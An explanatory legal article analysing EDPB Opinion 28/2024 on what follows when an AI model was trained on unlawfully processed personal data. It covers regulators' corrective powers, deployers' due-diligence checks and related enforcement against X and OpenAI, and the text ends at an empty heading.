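# EDPB Opinion 28/2024: what follows when an AI model was trained on unlawfully processed personal data

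## What was the Board asked about unlawfully trained models?

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers four questions about artificial intelligence that the Irish regulator put to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board). It dates from 17 December 2024. The Board brings together Europe's data protection regulators and works for consistent application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

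The fourth question is about a model that a developer trained on personal data without a legal basis, and that the developer or a customer now wants to use. A company can delete an unlawful mailing list, but it is less obvious what there is to delete with a model, because training turns text into numbers and the developer may have discarded the original dataset long before a regulator investigates.

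Suppose a developer uses web scraping (automated copying) to collect several million posts from public discussion forums, where people write about phone contracts, lost parcels and broken routers, some under their own names. The developer then trains a language model on the posts to answer customers' questions. The posts contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (the "data subject"). They are still personal data even though anyone can read them online. The developer is the controller because it decides why and how to process the posts.

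A controller may process personal data only on one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest. Legitimate interest requires a real interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a balance against the rights of the people concerned. *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, interprets the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as making legitimate interest the most likely basis for scraping. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The firm adds that the draft all but rules out consent, because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people who wrote the posts. Scraping is therefore not unlawful in itself, so the example must also assume that this developer's scraping and training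 fail the test for legitimate interest and that no other basis fits.

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) also requires the developer to be able to prove that it complied. A supervisory authority, which is a public data protection regulator such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), can ask for this proof.

### The Irish request

The DPC sent its questions to the Board on 4 September 2024, the day its High Court case against the social media company X ended. The case concerned Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July, X had changed its settings so that xAI could train Grok on EU users' public posts unless they opted out (Euronews, 2024). The DPC asked X to suspend processing data it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It alleged that the training breached the GDPR and that X had refused to stop it or to delay the next version of Grok, according to The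 Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

The DPC had gone to court on 8 August, using an urgent procedure it had never before used as lead authority for the whole European Economic Area (EEA). The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X's AI tool* (2024) gives its own account of the case. The court struck out the case because X agreed to keep permanently to an undertaking it had given in August, so no judge ruled on whether the training was lawful or what should happen to a model already trained on the posts. At the August hearing, though, Ms Justice Reynolds had observed that X did not bring in its extra safeguards until months after the processing began, and that data from those months were already going into Grok's training.

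Other complaints were waiting. In the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024), the DPC told the Board that people in Ireland and across the EEA had complained about AI training, and that supervisory authorities already disagreed on key issues. It put four questions:

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data?
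2. How should a controller that relies on legitimate interest show that this basis is appropriate for developing a model?
3. How should it show the same for processing that takes place after training?
4. If a model turns out to be the product of unlawfully processed personal data, what effect, if any, does this have on the lawfulness of its continued or later use?

Question 4 covers two cases. In the first, the model processes personal data, either alone or as part of an AI system (the model plus other components, such as a user interface). In the second, neither the model nor the system processes any. The DPC asked about the model's "processing or operation" to cover both cases, since a model that handles no personal data can operate without any processing in the GDPR's sense. The DPC limited all four questions to the GDPR and its counterpart for law enforcement, excluding the EU's AI Act.

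### What weight the Opinion carries

The Board replied under Article 64(2) GDPR, which lets any supervisory authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission ask for an opinion on a matter of general application. Such opinions do not decide individual cases. The Board wrote this one as a framework for supervisory authorities to use when they assess cases one by one, and said they should take "utmost account" of it. Controllers must still comply with the whole of the GDPR, and be able to prove it, whether or not the Opinion covers their situation.

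"Utmost account" probably overstates the weight regulators must give Opinion 28/2024. Meta sued the Board over another Article 64(2) opinion, on online platforms that make users choose between paying and consenting to targeted advertising. The EU General Court dismissed the case in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd contre Comité européen de la protection des données* (2025), but corrected the Board on this phrase. The GDPR requires regulators to take utmost account only of opinions under Article 64(1), which concern their specific draft decisions. The court held that opinions on general questions have no particular authority, although regulators have to take them into consideration. Meta appealed in July 2025, complaining of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning", according to MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025).

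The Opinion can still lead to a binding decision. If the authority leading a cross-border case departs from it in a draft decision, the matter may return to the Board, which can then adopt a decision that binds the authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that a company can challenge a binding decision that directly concerns it. Under the EU General Court's reasoning, the developer of the forum-trained model could not sue over the Opinion itself. It would have to wait until an authority or a national court applied the Opinion's reasoning to it, and then contest that decision.

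### What "unlawful" covers

In its answer to Question 4, the EDPB defined "unlawfulness" narrowly as a breach of the lawfulness principle in Article 5(1)(a) and of Article 6 GDPR. In most cases this means the developer had no legal basis. A developer that had a legal basis but never told people about the training, or built its system without proper safeguards, has also broken the GDPR. The Board acknowledged such breaches but did not analyse what they mean for later use of the model.

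The Board cited a judgment about an asylum file for its definition, the CJEU's *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte électronique judiciaire)* (2023), case C-60/22. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees had rejected a man's application for protection, he sued, and the office sent its electronic file on him to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court found that the office had not produced the complete record of processing required by Article 30 or the arrangement between joint controllers required by Article 26. It asked the CJEU whether these gaps made the processing "unlawful", because Article 17(1)(d) gives people a right to have unlawfully processed data erased.

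The Court of Justice answered that they did not. Article 6 exhaustively lists the grounds that make processing lawful, and keeping a record is not among them. The GDPR's structure supported this answer, since the "principles" are in Chapter II and the controller's "general obligations" are in Chapter IV. The fines supported it too, reaching €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for a missing record and €20 million or 4% for a breach of Articles 5 or 6. A missing record also does not show, by itself, that anyone's fundamental right to data protection has been infringed.

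This reasoning extends easily to poor design. The duty of data protection by design, in Article 25, is close to the record-keeping duty in Chapter IV and carries the same lower maximum fine. The reasoning fits transparency less well, because Article 5(1)(a) requires transparency alongside lawfulness and fairness, and nobody in C-60/22 had asked the Court about it. The Board's decision to set transparency aside rests on a distinction between neighbouring principles that the judgment supports only indirectly.

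In practice, a lack of transparency can also weaken a developer's claim to a legal basis. What a developer tells people affects what they can reasonably expect, and the EDPB considers reasonable expectations in the balancing test for legitimate interest. A forum user who did not know anyone was scraping her posts can complain about the lack of transparency, and the same facts help her argue that the developer had no legal basis.

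On one point the CJEU drew the circle wider than the Board did. To be lawful, it held, processing must also comply with Articles 7 to 11, which include the rules on sensitive data and on criminal convictions. The Board placed sensitive data on a list of provisions that the Opinion does not analyse:

- special categories of data, such as health, religion and political opinions (Article 9)
- automated decision-making, including profiling (Article 22)
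- compatibility of purposes, meaning whether a controller may reuse data for something other than the original purpose (Article 6(4))
- data protection impact assessments (Article 35)
- data protection by design (Article 25(1)).

The omission of sensitive data is serious for anything scraped from forums. The EDPB cites case law holding that if a controller collects a mixed dataset in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole operation under the prohibition in Article 9, unless an exception applies. Several million forum posts will almost certainly mention somebody's illness. The developer may therefore also face the stricter rules of Article 9, which the Board's answer on Question 4 does not cover. Compatibility of purposes would matter more if the forum's owner had trained the model on posts it originally collected to run the forum.

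### From two branches to three scenarios

The Board divides the life of a model into two phases. Development covers everything before the model goes into use, including writing the code, collecting and preparing the data, and training. Deployment covers everything from then on. Question 4 is about how a legal fault in development affects deployment, and the answer depends first on whether the forum users' data are still in the model.

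A language model is usually a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and these weights are the model's parameters. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished model has no searchable table of posts. But if one user signed forty posts about her router with her full name and the name of her village, training may adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the village after her name. A stranger who later types in her name may then get the village back.

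The EDPB describes personal data that remains in a model after training as "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form. If someone can obtain information about identifiable people in the training data, with means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous, even if only a machine can read the absorbed data. Broadly, a model counts as anonymous when the likelihood of obtaining such data from it is insignificant. The Board did not conclude that every model retains personal data, and it left the authorities to decide case by case.

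The DPC's two branches differed only on this issue. The Board also asked who uses the model, which matters because each controller is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. The two questions give three scenarios rather than four, because the Board treats an anonymous model the same way whoever uses it.

| | The developer uses the model | Another controller uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model retains personal data** | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
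| **The model is anonymous before deployment** | Scenario 3 | Scenario 3 |

In scenario 1, the developer runs the forum-trained model in its own customer-service chatbot. In scenario 2, the developer supplies the model to a phone company, which uses it in a chatbot on its own website and decides for itself what the chatbot is for. In scenario 3, the developer makes the model anonymous before either company uses it.

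The rows and columns may not be fully independent. Whether data are anonymous can vary between entities, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The same dataset can then be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). If this also holds for models, identical copies of the forum-trained model could be personal data for the developer and anonymous for the phone company.

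## What can authorities order, and may the developer keep using its own model?

After finding that a developer trained a model unlawfully, a supervisory authority can fine the developer, restrict what it does with the model or, at the extreme, order it to erase the model. These powers are relevant to all three scenarios the Board considered. In scenario 1, the developer keeps using its own model. If the authority has not restricted that use or ordered erasure, the use is not automatically lawful or unlawful.

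### What an authority can impose

Article 58(2) GDPR lists an authority's corrective powers. The EDPB leaves the choice among them to the authority, which must pick measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate in each case.

The Board cites the CJEU's *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), case C-768/21, for this discretion. An employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorisation. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The regulator in Hesse took no action against the bank, and the customer sued to have it fined. The Court held that an authority need not use a corrective power if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the breach and ensure full enforcement of the GDPR. The forum developer could not rely on this judgment as easily as the bank, because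 its model may still hold forum users' data, whereas the employee had stopped looking at the customer's data.

Paragraph 114 of the Opinion gives examples of measures, which would affect the forum-trained model very differently:

| Measure | Effect on the forum-trained model |
|---|---|
| Fine | None; the developer pays and can go on using it |
| Temporary limit on processing | The chatbot goes offline, or loses some functions, for a time |
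| Erasure of part of the dataset | None on the weights; the developer loses the posts it processed unlawfully |
| Erasure of the whole dataset | None on the weights; the developer loses all its training text |
| Erasure of the model | The model is gone, along with any data absorbed in its weights |

Erasing the whole dataset, the model or both is a fallback for cases where erasing only the unlawful part is not possible, and even then it must be proportionate. The Board did not explain when partial erasure counts as impossible. The better reading is probably that partial erasure rules out stronger measures only if it also deals with the data in the model. Suppose the developer trained on both the forum posts and its own product manuals but kept the files separate. It could easily delete the posts, but the weights would still reflect them. On a literal reading, partial erasure would be possible,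 so the authority could not go further and the absorbed data would stay in the model.

These are only examples. Article 58(2)(f) also allows a permanent ban on processing, which would keep the model out of use without destroying it. Authorities enforcing the AI Act and courts hearing liability claims can also take their own measures.

To decide whether a measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate, an authority may consider, among other things:

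- how much risk the processing creates for the people concerned
- how serious the breach is
- whether the measure is technically and financially feasible
- how much personal data is involved.

The forum-trained model used a large volume of data, but most posts about broken routers carry less risk than medical records would. Feasibility depends on the size of the model. A small customer-service model may be cheap to replace, which makes an erasure order easier to justify. Erasing a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros to train would be harder to justify on this factor. This favours the largest developers, but they will usually have processed more personal data too, which counts against them.

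An authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data on its own initiative. In *Újpesti Polgármesteri Hivatal* (2024), case C-46/23, a Budapest district council had obtained data from the state treasury and a government office to find residents eligible for pandemic aid. Hungary's regulator ordered the council to erase the data of eligible people who had never applied. The council argued that erasure required a request from the people concerned. The CJEU disagreed, and held that the power applies whether the controller got the data from the person or from another source. The Board's *Opinion 39/2021* (2021) had already concluded that no request is needed. This matters for scraping because people can request deletion under Article 17, but they will not do so if they don't know that a developer has copied their posts.

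### Could an authority order retraining?

In paragraph 114, the Board gives retraining as an example of what the controller can do to put the unlawfulness right, not as a measure an authority may impose. The authority may take such steps into account when it assesses whether a measure is proportionate. A developer that offers to retrain its model without the forum posts by a fixed date therefore has an argument against immediate erasure. It might also propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch.

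An authority might be able to compel retraining under Article 58(2)(d), which lets it order a controller to bring processing into compliance with the GDPR, where appropriate in a specified manner and within a specified period. This wording is broad enough to cover retraining. The judgment in C-46/23 supports a broad reading, because the CJEU based the power to order erasure on both Article 58(2)(d) and Article 58(2)(g), although only Article 58(2)(g) mentions erasure.

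If the model retains personal data, the developer is still processing those data by storing and using them. This weakens the objection that training is finished and can't be brought into compliance. An authority could order the developer to stop using the current model unless it retrains without the posts. The developer would remain free to abandon the chatbot, which could answer the objection that the GDPR regulates what companies do with personal data and does not oblige them to build new products. The order would also have to cover the old model, since training a replacement removes nothing from existing copies.

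### The developer's later use

In scenario 1, a developer ordered to delete the data cannot keep processing that data when running the chatbot.

Italian law may have a similar effect without an order. Article 2-decies of Italy's data protection code bars the use of personal data that a controller has processed in breach of data protection rules. The Board cites it in a footnote as a national rule that authorities may have to take into account. The provision appears to cover more than the Board's definition of unlawfulness, since it is not limited to breaches of Article 6. But it refers to data, not models, so a regulator would have to argue that running a model that retains personal data amounts to using those data.

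If no order or national rule decides whether the developer may keep using the model, the Board tells authorities to assess whether development and deployment have separate purposes and are therefore separate processing activities. It does not say what follows from the answer. Presumably, if both phases serve a single purpose, using the model continues the processing that lacked a legal basis, and the developer will struggle to defend that use. If the purposes are separate, deployment needs its own legal basis and its own assessment.

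When the developer relies on legitimate interest to deploy the model, the authority should consider the unlawful training in the balancing test, for instance because it increases the risks to data subjects or because they may not expect the later use. The Board concluded only that unlawful training "may" make the later processing unlawful.

### Applying this to the forum-trained model

If an authority finds that the developer had no legal basis for the training, a proportionate response might be a fine and a temporary limit on the chatbot while the developer retrains without the posts. The old model could then be erased. Immediate erasure would be easier to justify if tests showed that strangers could readily obtain users' names and villages, or if the developer refused to retrain.

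If the authority imposes only a fine, the developer will still find it hard to argue that training the model and using it are separate purposes, because it did both to answer customers' questions. A company that trained a general-purpose model and later built a customer-service product on it would have a better argument.

If the authority accepts that the purposes are separate, the developer must show that its interest in running the chatbot outweighs the users' rights. A filter that stops the chatbot from revealing names would help. The woman who signed her router posts years ago could not have expected a chatbot to learn from them, and that would count against the developer.

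The reason the training was unlawful should matter too. If the developer collected far more personal data than it needed, the excess may still be in the weights when the chatbot launches. If the training failed the balancing test because people had no real chance to object, an opt-out and a filter added before launch could remedy some of the harm.

### Is case-by-case review too uncertain?

Under this approach, neither the developer nor the forum user can predict the result. The Board chose it because investigating specific models is the authorities' task, models vary widely, the technology changes quickly, and much depends on the role each party played.

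These are good reasons not to prescribe a single outcome, but they do not rule out a starting presumption. The Board could have said that using a model for the purpose it was unlawfully trained for is presumed unlawful unless the developer shows otherwise. It could also have worked through an example.

The judgment in C-768/21 supports the Board on remedies, since the GDPR gives authorities their discretion and an opinion cannot take it away. The Board could have taken a firmer position on whether the later processing has a legal basis, because that is a question of law. The accountability principle partly makes up for the lack of one, because it requires the developer to prove that its use of the model is lawful.

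### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of December 2026, no EU authority appears to have publicly ordered a developer to erase or retrain a generative AI model. The best-known decision on unlawful training is Italian, and a court has annulled it.

The Italian regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On 30 March it imposed an immediate temporary limitation on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, which it later lifted on conditions (Chiara, 2025). Within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). A temporary limit can therefore change a company's conduct quickly, although these changes did not undo the training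 of existing models.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other breaches, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before training began. Neither the fine nor the campaign required OpenAI to alter the models.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was no longer competent. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the lead authority for a company's cross-border cases is the regulator in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, so the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had a legal basis for the training.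 The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when it received the ruling, and no appeal appears to have become public since.

The court relied heavily on an earlier EDPB opinion about changes of establishment, calling it an authoritative guide to interpretation even though it is soft law. National courts may therefore give Opinion 28/2024 more weight than the EU General Court's reasoning suggests.

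*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the ruling may leave no regulator competent to act on some conduct. The Garante loses its competence once the Irish establishment exists, but it is doubtful that Ireland gains competence over breaches that ended before then. The problem should be smaller in scenario 1, because a developer that still runs a model containing personal data is processing that data now. The lead authority can examine this processing even if no authority could punish the original training.

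Ireland's inquiry into Grok could become a more direct test. The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened it on 11 April 2025 to examine Grok's training on public posts by X's European users, including whether the processing was lawful. It appears not to have issued a decision by December 2026. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry into X, which concerns sexualised images made with Grok rather than training.

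Most of the DPC's work on AI happens without formal decisions. According to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), the regulator engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC describes this supervision as voluntary and aimed at influencing a product before any processing starts. It can prevent unlawful training, but when it fails, there is little precedent for what to do with the model.

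In November 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO.

On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extract from private messages, and the DPC had secured commitments that they would not. It considers such training a serious intrusion on both users and the people who write to them, and considers that it does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also committed not to train on special category data, such as health data, and talks on this continue. The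 DPC said it would take further regulatory action where necessary.

These commitments are about future training. X had reportedly already used some of the Grok Bot material, and the DPC did not say what should happen to any model trained on it.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a European Commission proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission sent it to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Parliament will probably agree its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The two must then negotiate with the Commission, so the changes to the GDPR are not yet law. Separate changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

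The Council's text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, stating that a controller may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Commentators disagree about what this would mean for unlawful training. KIberblick reads it as confirming a legal basis that many developers already use and keeping the balancing test. On that reading, a developer could still fail the test, and the consequences of unlawful training would matter as much as before. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use personal data for AI. If noyb is right, few developers would lack a legal basis. A new rule would not normally make earlier training lawful, but it could help a developer justify its continued use of a model.

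White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. A model could therefore still contain personal data under the new rules.

The text would also create a limited exception for sensitive data. In a paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested confining it to "incidental and residual" processing, meaning data that end up in a training set without the developer seeking them. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

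Under paragraph 114 of the Opinion, an authority that finds partial erasure impossible may consider ordering the erasure of the whole dataset or the model. The Council's exception would instead let the developer keep the model and block the outputs. But it would cover only incidental sensitive data and would not help a developer that had no legal basis for the training as a whole.

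## What must a company check before deploying someone else's model?

A company that deploys another organisation's model must show that its own use is lawful, and the Board expects it to have looked into how the developer trained the model. Paragraphs 124 to 132 of the Opinion cover this situation as scenario 2, in which the unlawfully trained model still contains personal data. Authorities should assess the two companies separately, so fining the developer does not determine whether the deployer may use the model.

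Suppose two organisations use the forum-trained model. An online shop sends its customers' questions to the developer's servers and displays the answers on its website. A private hospital downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, where staff use it to draft replies to patients' messages.

### Who is responsible for which processing

Authorities first have to settle each party's role, because a party's obligations depend on its role. The DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual outcomes. An organisation that runs a model on its own servers purely for its own purposes, as the hospital does, is normally the sole controller. If it instead uses an outside provider's cloud service for its own purposes, the provider is often its processor, meaning a company that handles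 personal data on a controller's behalf. The two then need a contract under Article 28 GDPR.

The shop fits this second description only in part. The developer may be a processor for the questions from the shop's customers but a controller for the forum users' data in the weights, which it stores for its own business and makes available to all its own clients. The EDPB describes the deployer in scenario 2 as a controller that "acquired the AI model and processes the personal data by itself". The shop has acquired only access to the model, but it does process a forum user's data if her name and village appear in an answer on its website.

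The Board did not say whether a customer like this has the full duty to check. German guidance does not settle the question either, because a later DSK paper on AI systems expressly excludes models that a company connects through an interface. The shop should still check, since it chose to put the chatbot on its site and must account for the personal data it processes there.

Two organisations that decide together why and how to process data are joint controllers. According to the DSK, they can also be joint controllers when their separate decisions complement each other and neither could carry out the processing alone. If the shop had supplied its own chat logs for training and helped to choose the forums, it might be jointly responsible for the training. It would then be responsible for the missing legal basis as well as for failing to notice the developer's breach.

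### The "appropriate assessment"

Under paragraph 129, authorities should take into account whether the deployer made an "appropriate assessment" to ascertain that the developer had not processed personal data unlawfully. The Board gives some examples of what to look at:

- the source of the data
- whether the data came from a personal data breach, such as a leaked customer database
- whether the model results from an infringement of the GDPR, particularly one that an authority or court has established.

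A deployer can do much of this checking without seeing the dataset. It can ask the developer which forums it scraped, when, and on what legal basis, and it can search regulators' published decisions. Orrick's *EDBP Opinion on AI Models and Personal Data Has Implications* (2025) suggests that the companies address these questions before signing a contract. The deployer can still choose another supplier at that point.

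These criteria serve to establish whether the deployer "could not ignore" that the training was unlawful. The phrase probably follows French legal usage, in which a person who *ne pouvait ignorer* a fact is treated as having known it. On that reading, a deployer is responsible for noticing an obvious infringement even if it never learned of it.

France's regulator, the CNIL, applies similar wording to datasets. A company may not reuse a dataset if its creation was manifestly unlawful, or if the company "cannot ignore" that the dataset breaches the GDPR or other rules, such as those on computer security. Reusing a manifestly illegal dataset may also amount to the French criminal offence of concealment. But the CNIL does not always require in-depth checks before a company reuses a dataset freely available online. If the same approach applies to models, the shop would have to react to clear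 warning signs but would not have to audit the developer.

In the German guidance *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung*, Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues (2026) apply scenario 2 to public bodies in Bavaria. They cite an article by Keber and List, who argue that a model's illegality is likely to be obvious if the deployer has no information about the training data and has made no reasonable effort to get any. This discourages wilful ignorance, but it conflates two questions. A deployer's failure to ask is good evidence that it made no proper assessment, but little evidence of whether the developer broke the law. Slides by the Bayerisches Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht (2025), Bavaria's regulator for the private sector, separate whether the controller checked from whether the illegality was obvious or established by a court or authority.

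The consequences for a deployer that does not check are also unclear. According to Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* (2026), the Board warns that deployers can face enforcement action solely for not checking. But in the Opinion, the Board only tells authorities to take the assessment into account. Skipping the check might breach the accountability principle, but it would not prove that the deployer lacked a legal basis.

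### How deep the check must go

How detailed a check authorities expect depends partly on the risk that deployment creates for the people whose data the developer used to train the model. For the hospital, those people are the forum users, not its patients. The patients' messages are sensitive and need their own safeguards, but they do not by themselves require a closer look at the forum posts.

The hospital's use may even be safer for the forum users than the shop's. Only staff can question the hospital's model, and they can read each draft before sending it. Anyone can use the shop's chatbot, so a stranger could type in the name of the woman who posted about her router and learn the name of her village. But the hospital holds the weights, and anyone who stole a copy could search it for personal data without limits or supervision. The Board did not specify how many checks, or which kinds,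 such risks require.

### What AI Act documents can show

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up an EU declaration of conformity. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must state that the system complies with EU data protection law.

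The EDPB says that authorities may take into account a provider's declaration that its AI system complies with data protection law, but that the declaration may not be conclusive. Providers write the declaration themselves, and no data protection authority has to confirm it. It also covers the system, while the unlawful processing took place when a developer, possibly another company, trained the model inside it. Guttenberg and colleagues conclude that a deployer must never rely on the declaration alone.

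Many deployers will not have a declaration to rely on yet. The AI Act originally required one for most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed the duty to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The shop's chatbot and the hospital's drafting tool are probably not high-risk anyway. A system the hospital built on the model to prioritise emergency patients would be high-risk, and the hospital could then be the provider and have to sign the declaration itself.

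Public summaries of training data may be more useful. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish one, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers the main datasets, the period of scraping and the most heavily scraped internet domains. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs. A model built only to answer customers' questions may not count as general-purpose, in which case its developer need not publish a summary.

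A summary does not give the developer's legal basis or show whether a particular person's posts are in the data. But if it names a forum, the deployer can look up that forum's rules on scraping. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports that, under the draft Guidelines 03/2026, people cannot reasonably expect their posts to be used for AI training if the platform technically blocks scraping and expressly forbids such use. Even a small shop could do this check, provided it finds the rules that applied when the developer collected the posts.

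The deployer can also ask whether the developer has checked its model for personal data. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) describes a method providers can use.

### Data the developer obtained from others

The developer may not have scraped the forums itself. The draft Guidelines 03/2026 also cover companies that train generative AI on datasets scraped by someone else. The company that scraped the data and the company that reuses it are in principle separate controllers, each responsible for its own processing. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) therefore advises buyers to consider checking where a dataset came from.

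The draft could also make it easier to trace data through the supply chain. According to PPC Land, the Board recommends that developers who use someone else's dataset should link to the original scraper's website and explain the conditions of collection. Sidley adds that good practice may include publishing the original controller's contact details. The shop or the hospital could then question the company that collected the posts.

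These recommendations are for companies that train models, not those that only use them. The draft would cover the hospital if it bought scraped medical discussions to train the model further. The hospital would then be a developer as well as a deployer, and would need a legal basis for the further training.

The Board's draft does not cover data brokers that scrape and sell datasets but do not train models, although the GDPR still applies to them. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objected in October 2026 that these brokers will not follow the draft's recommendations on what to do before scraping, such as defining which data to collect and securing a legal basis. This matters to deployers because a broker may be the only company that knows how it collected the posts.

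Alston & Bird explains that, under the draft, a controller using a model in an AI system should continuously monitor the model's outputs and prevent it from generating special category data. The controller can do this by strengthening filters or restricting what users may ask.

### The deployer's own legal basis

A deployer that relies on legitimate interest must carry out its own assessment. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this legal basis, adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, require the controller to assess and document all the conditions before processing starts. A hospital relying on this basis, for example, must investigate a model's origins before installing it.

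The necessity test could be a serious obstacle, because a controller cannot rely on legitimate interest if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. If another developer offers an equally good customer-service model trained without the forum users' data, the shop will struggle to show that it needs this one. But the shop can only compare the two if it can find out enough about the alternative, which may be just as opaque.

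As in scenario 1, the balancing test takes into account the nature and severity of the original illegality. Training on leaked medical records would weigh much more heavily against a deployer than if the developer had trained the model on public posts after misjudging its own balancing test.

Technical protections also count, and the EDPB mentions filters or access limits that the developer put in place and the deployer "cannot circumvent or influence". If the developer blocks names on its own servers, the shop cannot turn the block off. The hospital could remove a separate filter supplied with the weights, and might be able to weaken protections within the model by training it further. The same safeguard may therefore help the shop more than the hospital.

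Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft scraping guidelines, argues that filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data remain in the weights and a filter only keeps them out of the output. That is a fair objection to treating a filter as erasure. But filters should still count in the balancing test, because a forum user is better off if strangers cannot learn the name of her village from the chatbot.

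The Board discussed only legitimate interest as the deployer's legal basis. A public hospital would more likely rely on its public task, and the Opinion does not explain how unlawful training would affect that basis.

### If an infringement comes to light later

When a controller erases personal data under Article 17(1) GDPR, for instance because the processing was unlawful (Article 17(1)(d)), Article 19 requires it to notify each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The Board says that Articles 17(1)(d) and 19 may be relevant in scenario 2, depending on the circumstances.

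If the developer has to erase the forum users' data from its model, Article 19 may require it to tell the hospital, which received the data with the weights. But the developer may not know who downloaded the weights, and could argue that finding every recipient is impossible. It is less clear whether the shop counts as a recipient, because it received the model's answers and not the model. Article 19 doesn't require notice of a fine without erasure, so both deployers' contracts should also require the developer to report investigations and findings.

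Article 19 requires the developer to notify the hospital, but does not itself require the hospital to delete its copy. A forum user could ask the hospital to erase her data. She could argue that the developer's breach is enough, because Article 17(1)(d) refers to data that "have been unlawfully processed" without specifying by which controller. The hospital could reply that its own processing has a valid legal basis. The Board did not choose between these readings.

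In practice, the two deployers could proceed as follows:

| | Shop using the interface | Hospital running the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask before launch** | Which forums, dates and legal basis? Has any authority investigated? Which filters run on the developer's servers? | The same about sources, legal basis and investigations. How easily can someone extract personal data? How will the developer send notices? |
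| **Record** | The answers, a search of regulators' decisions, the balancing test and each change of model | The same, plus the exact version of the weights, the location of every copy and any further training |
| **Do after a finding** | Obtain the decision, ask what the developer will change and repeat the balancing test. Suspend the chatbot or change supplier if the test fails | Restrict access and repeat the balancing test. If it fails, stop using the model and delete all copies, including backups and versions trained further |

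Once an authority publishes a finding against the developer, neither deployer can plausibly claim ignorance. The Board set no deadline for replacing the model, and it did not say whether a careful check protects a deployer misled by the developer. Such a check should at least reduce the risk of a large fine, because Article 83 GDPR requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. The check would not give the deployer a legal basis if it lacked one.

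### Can deployers check training data they cannot see?

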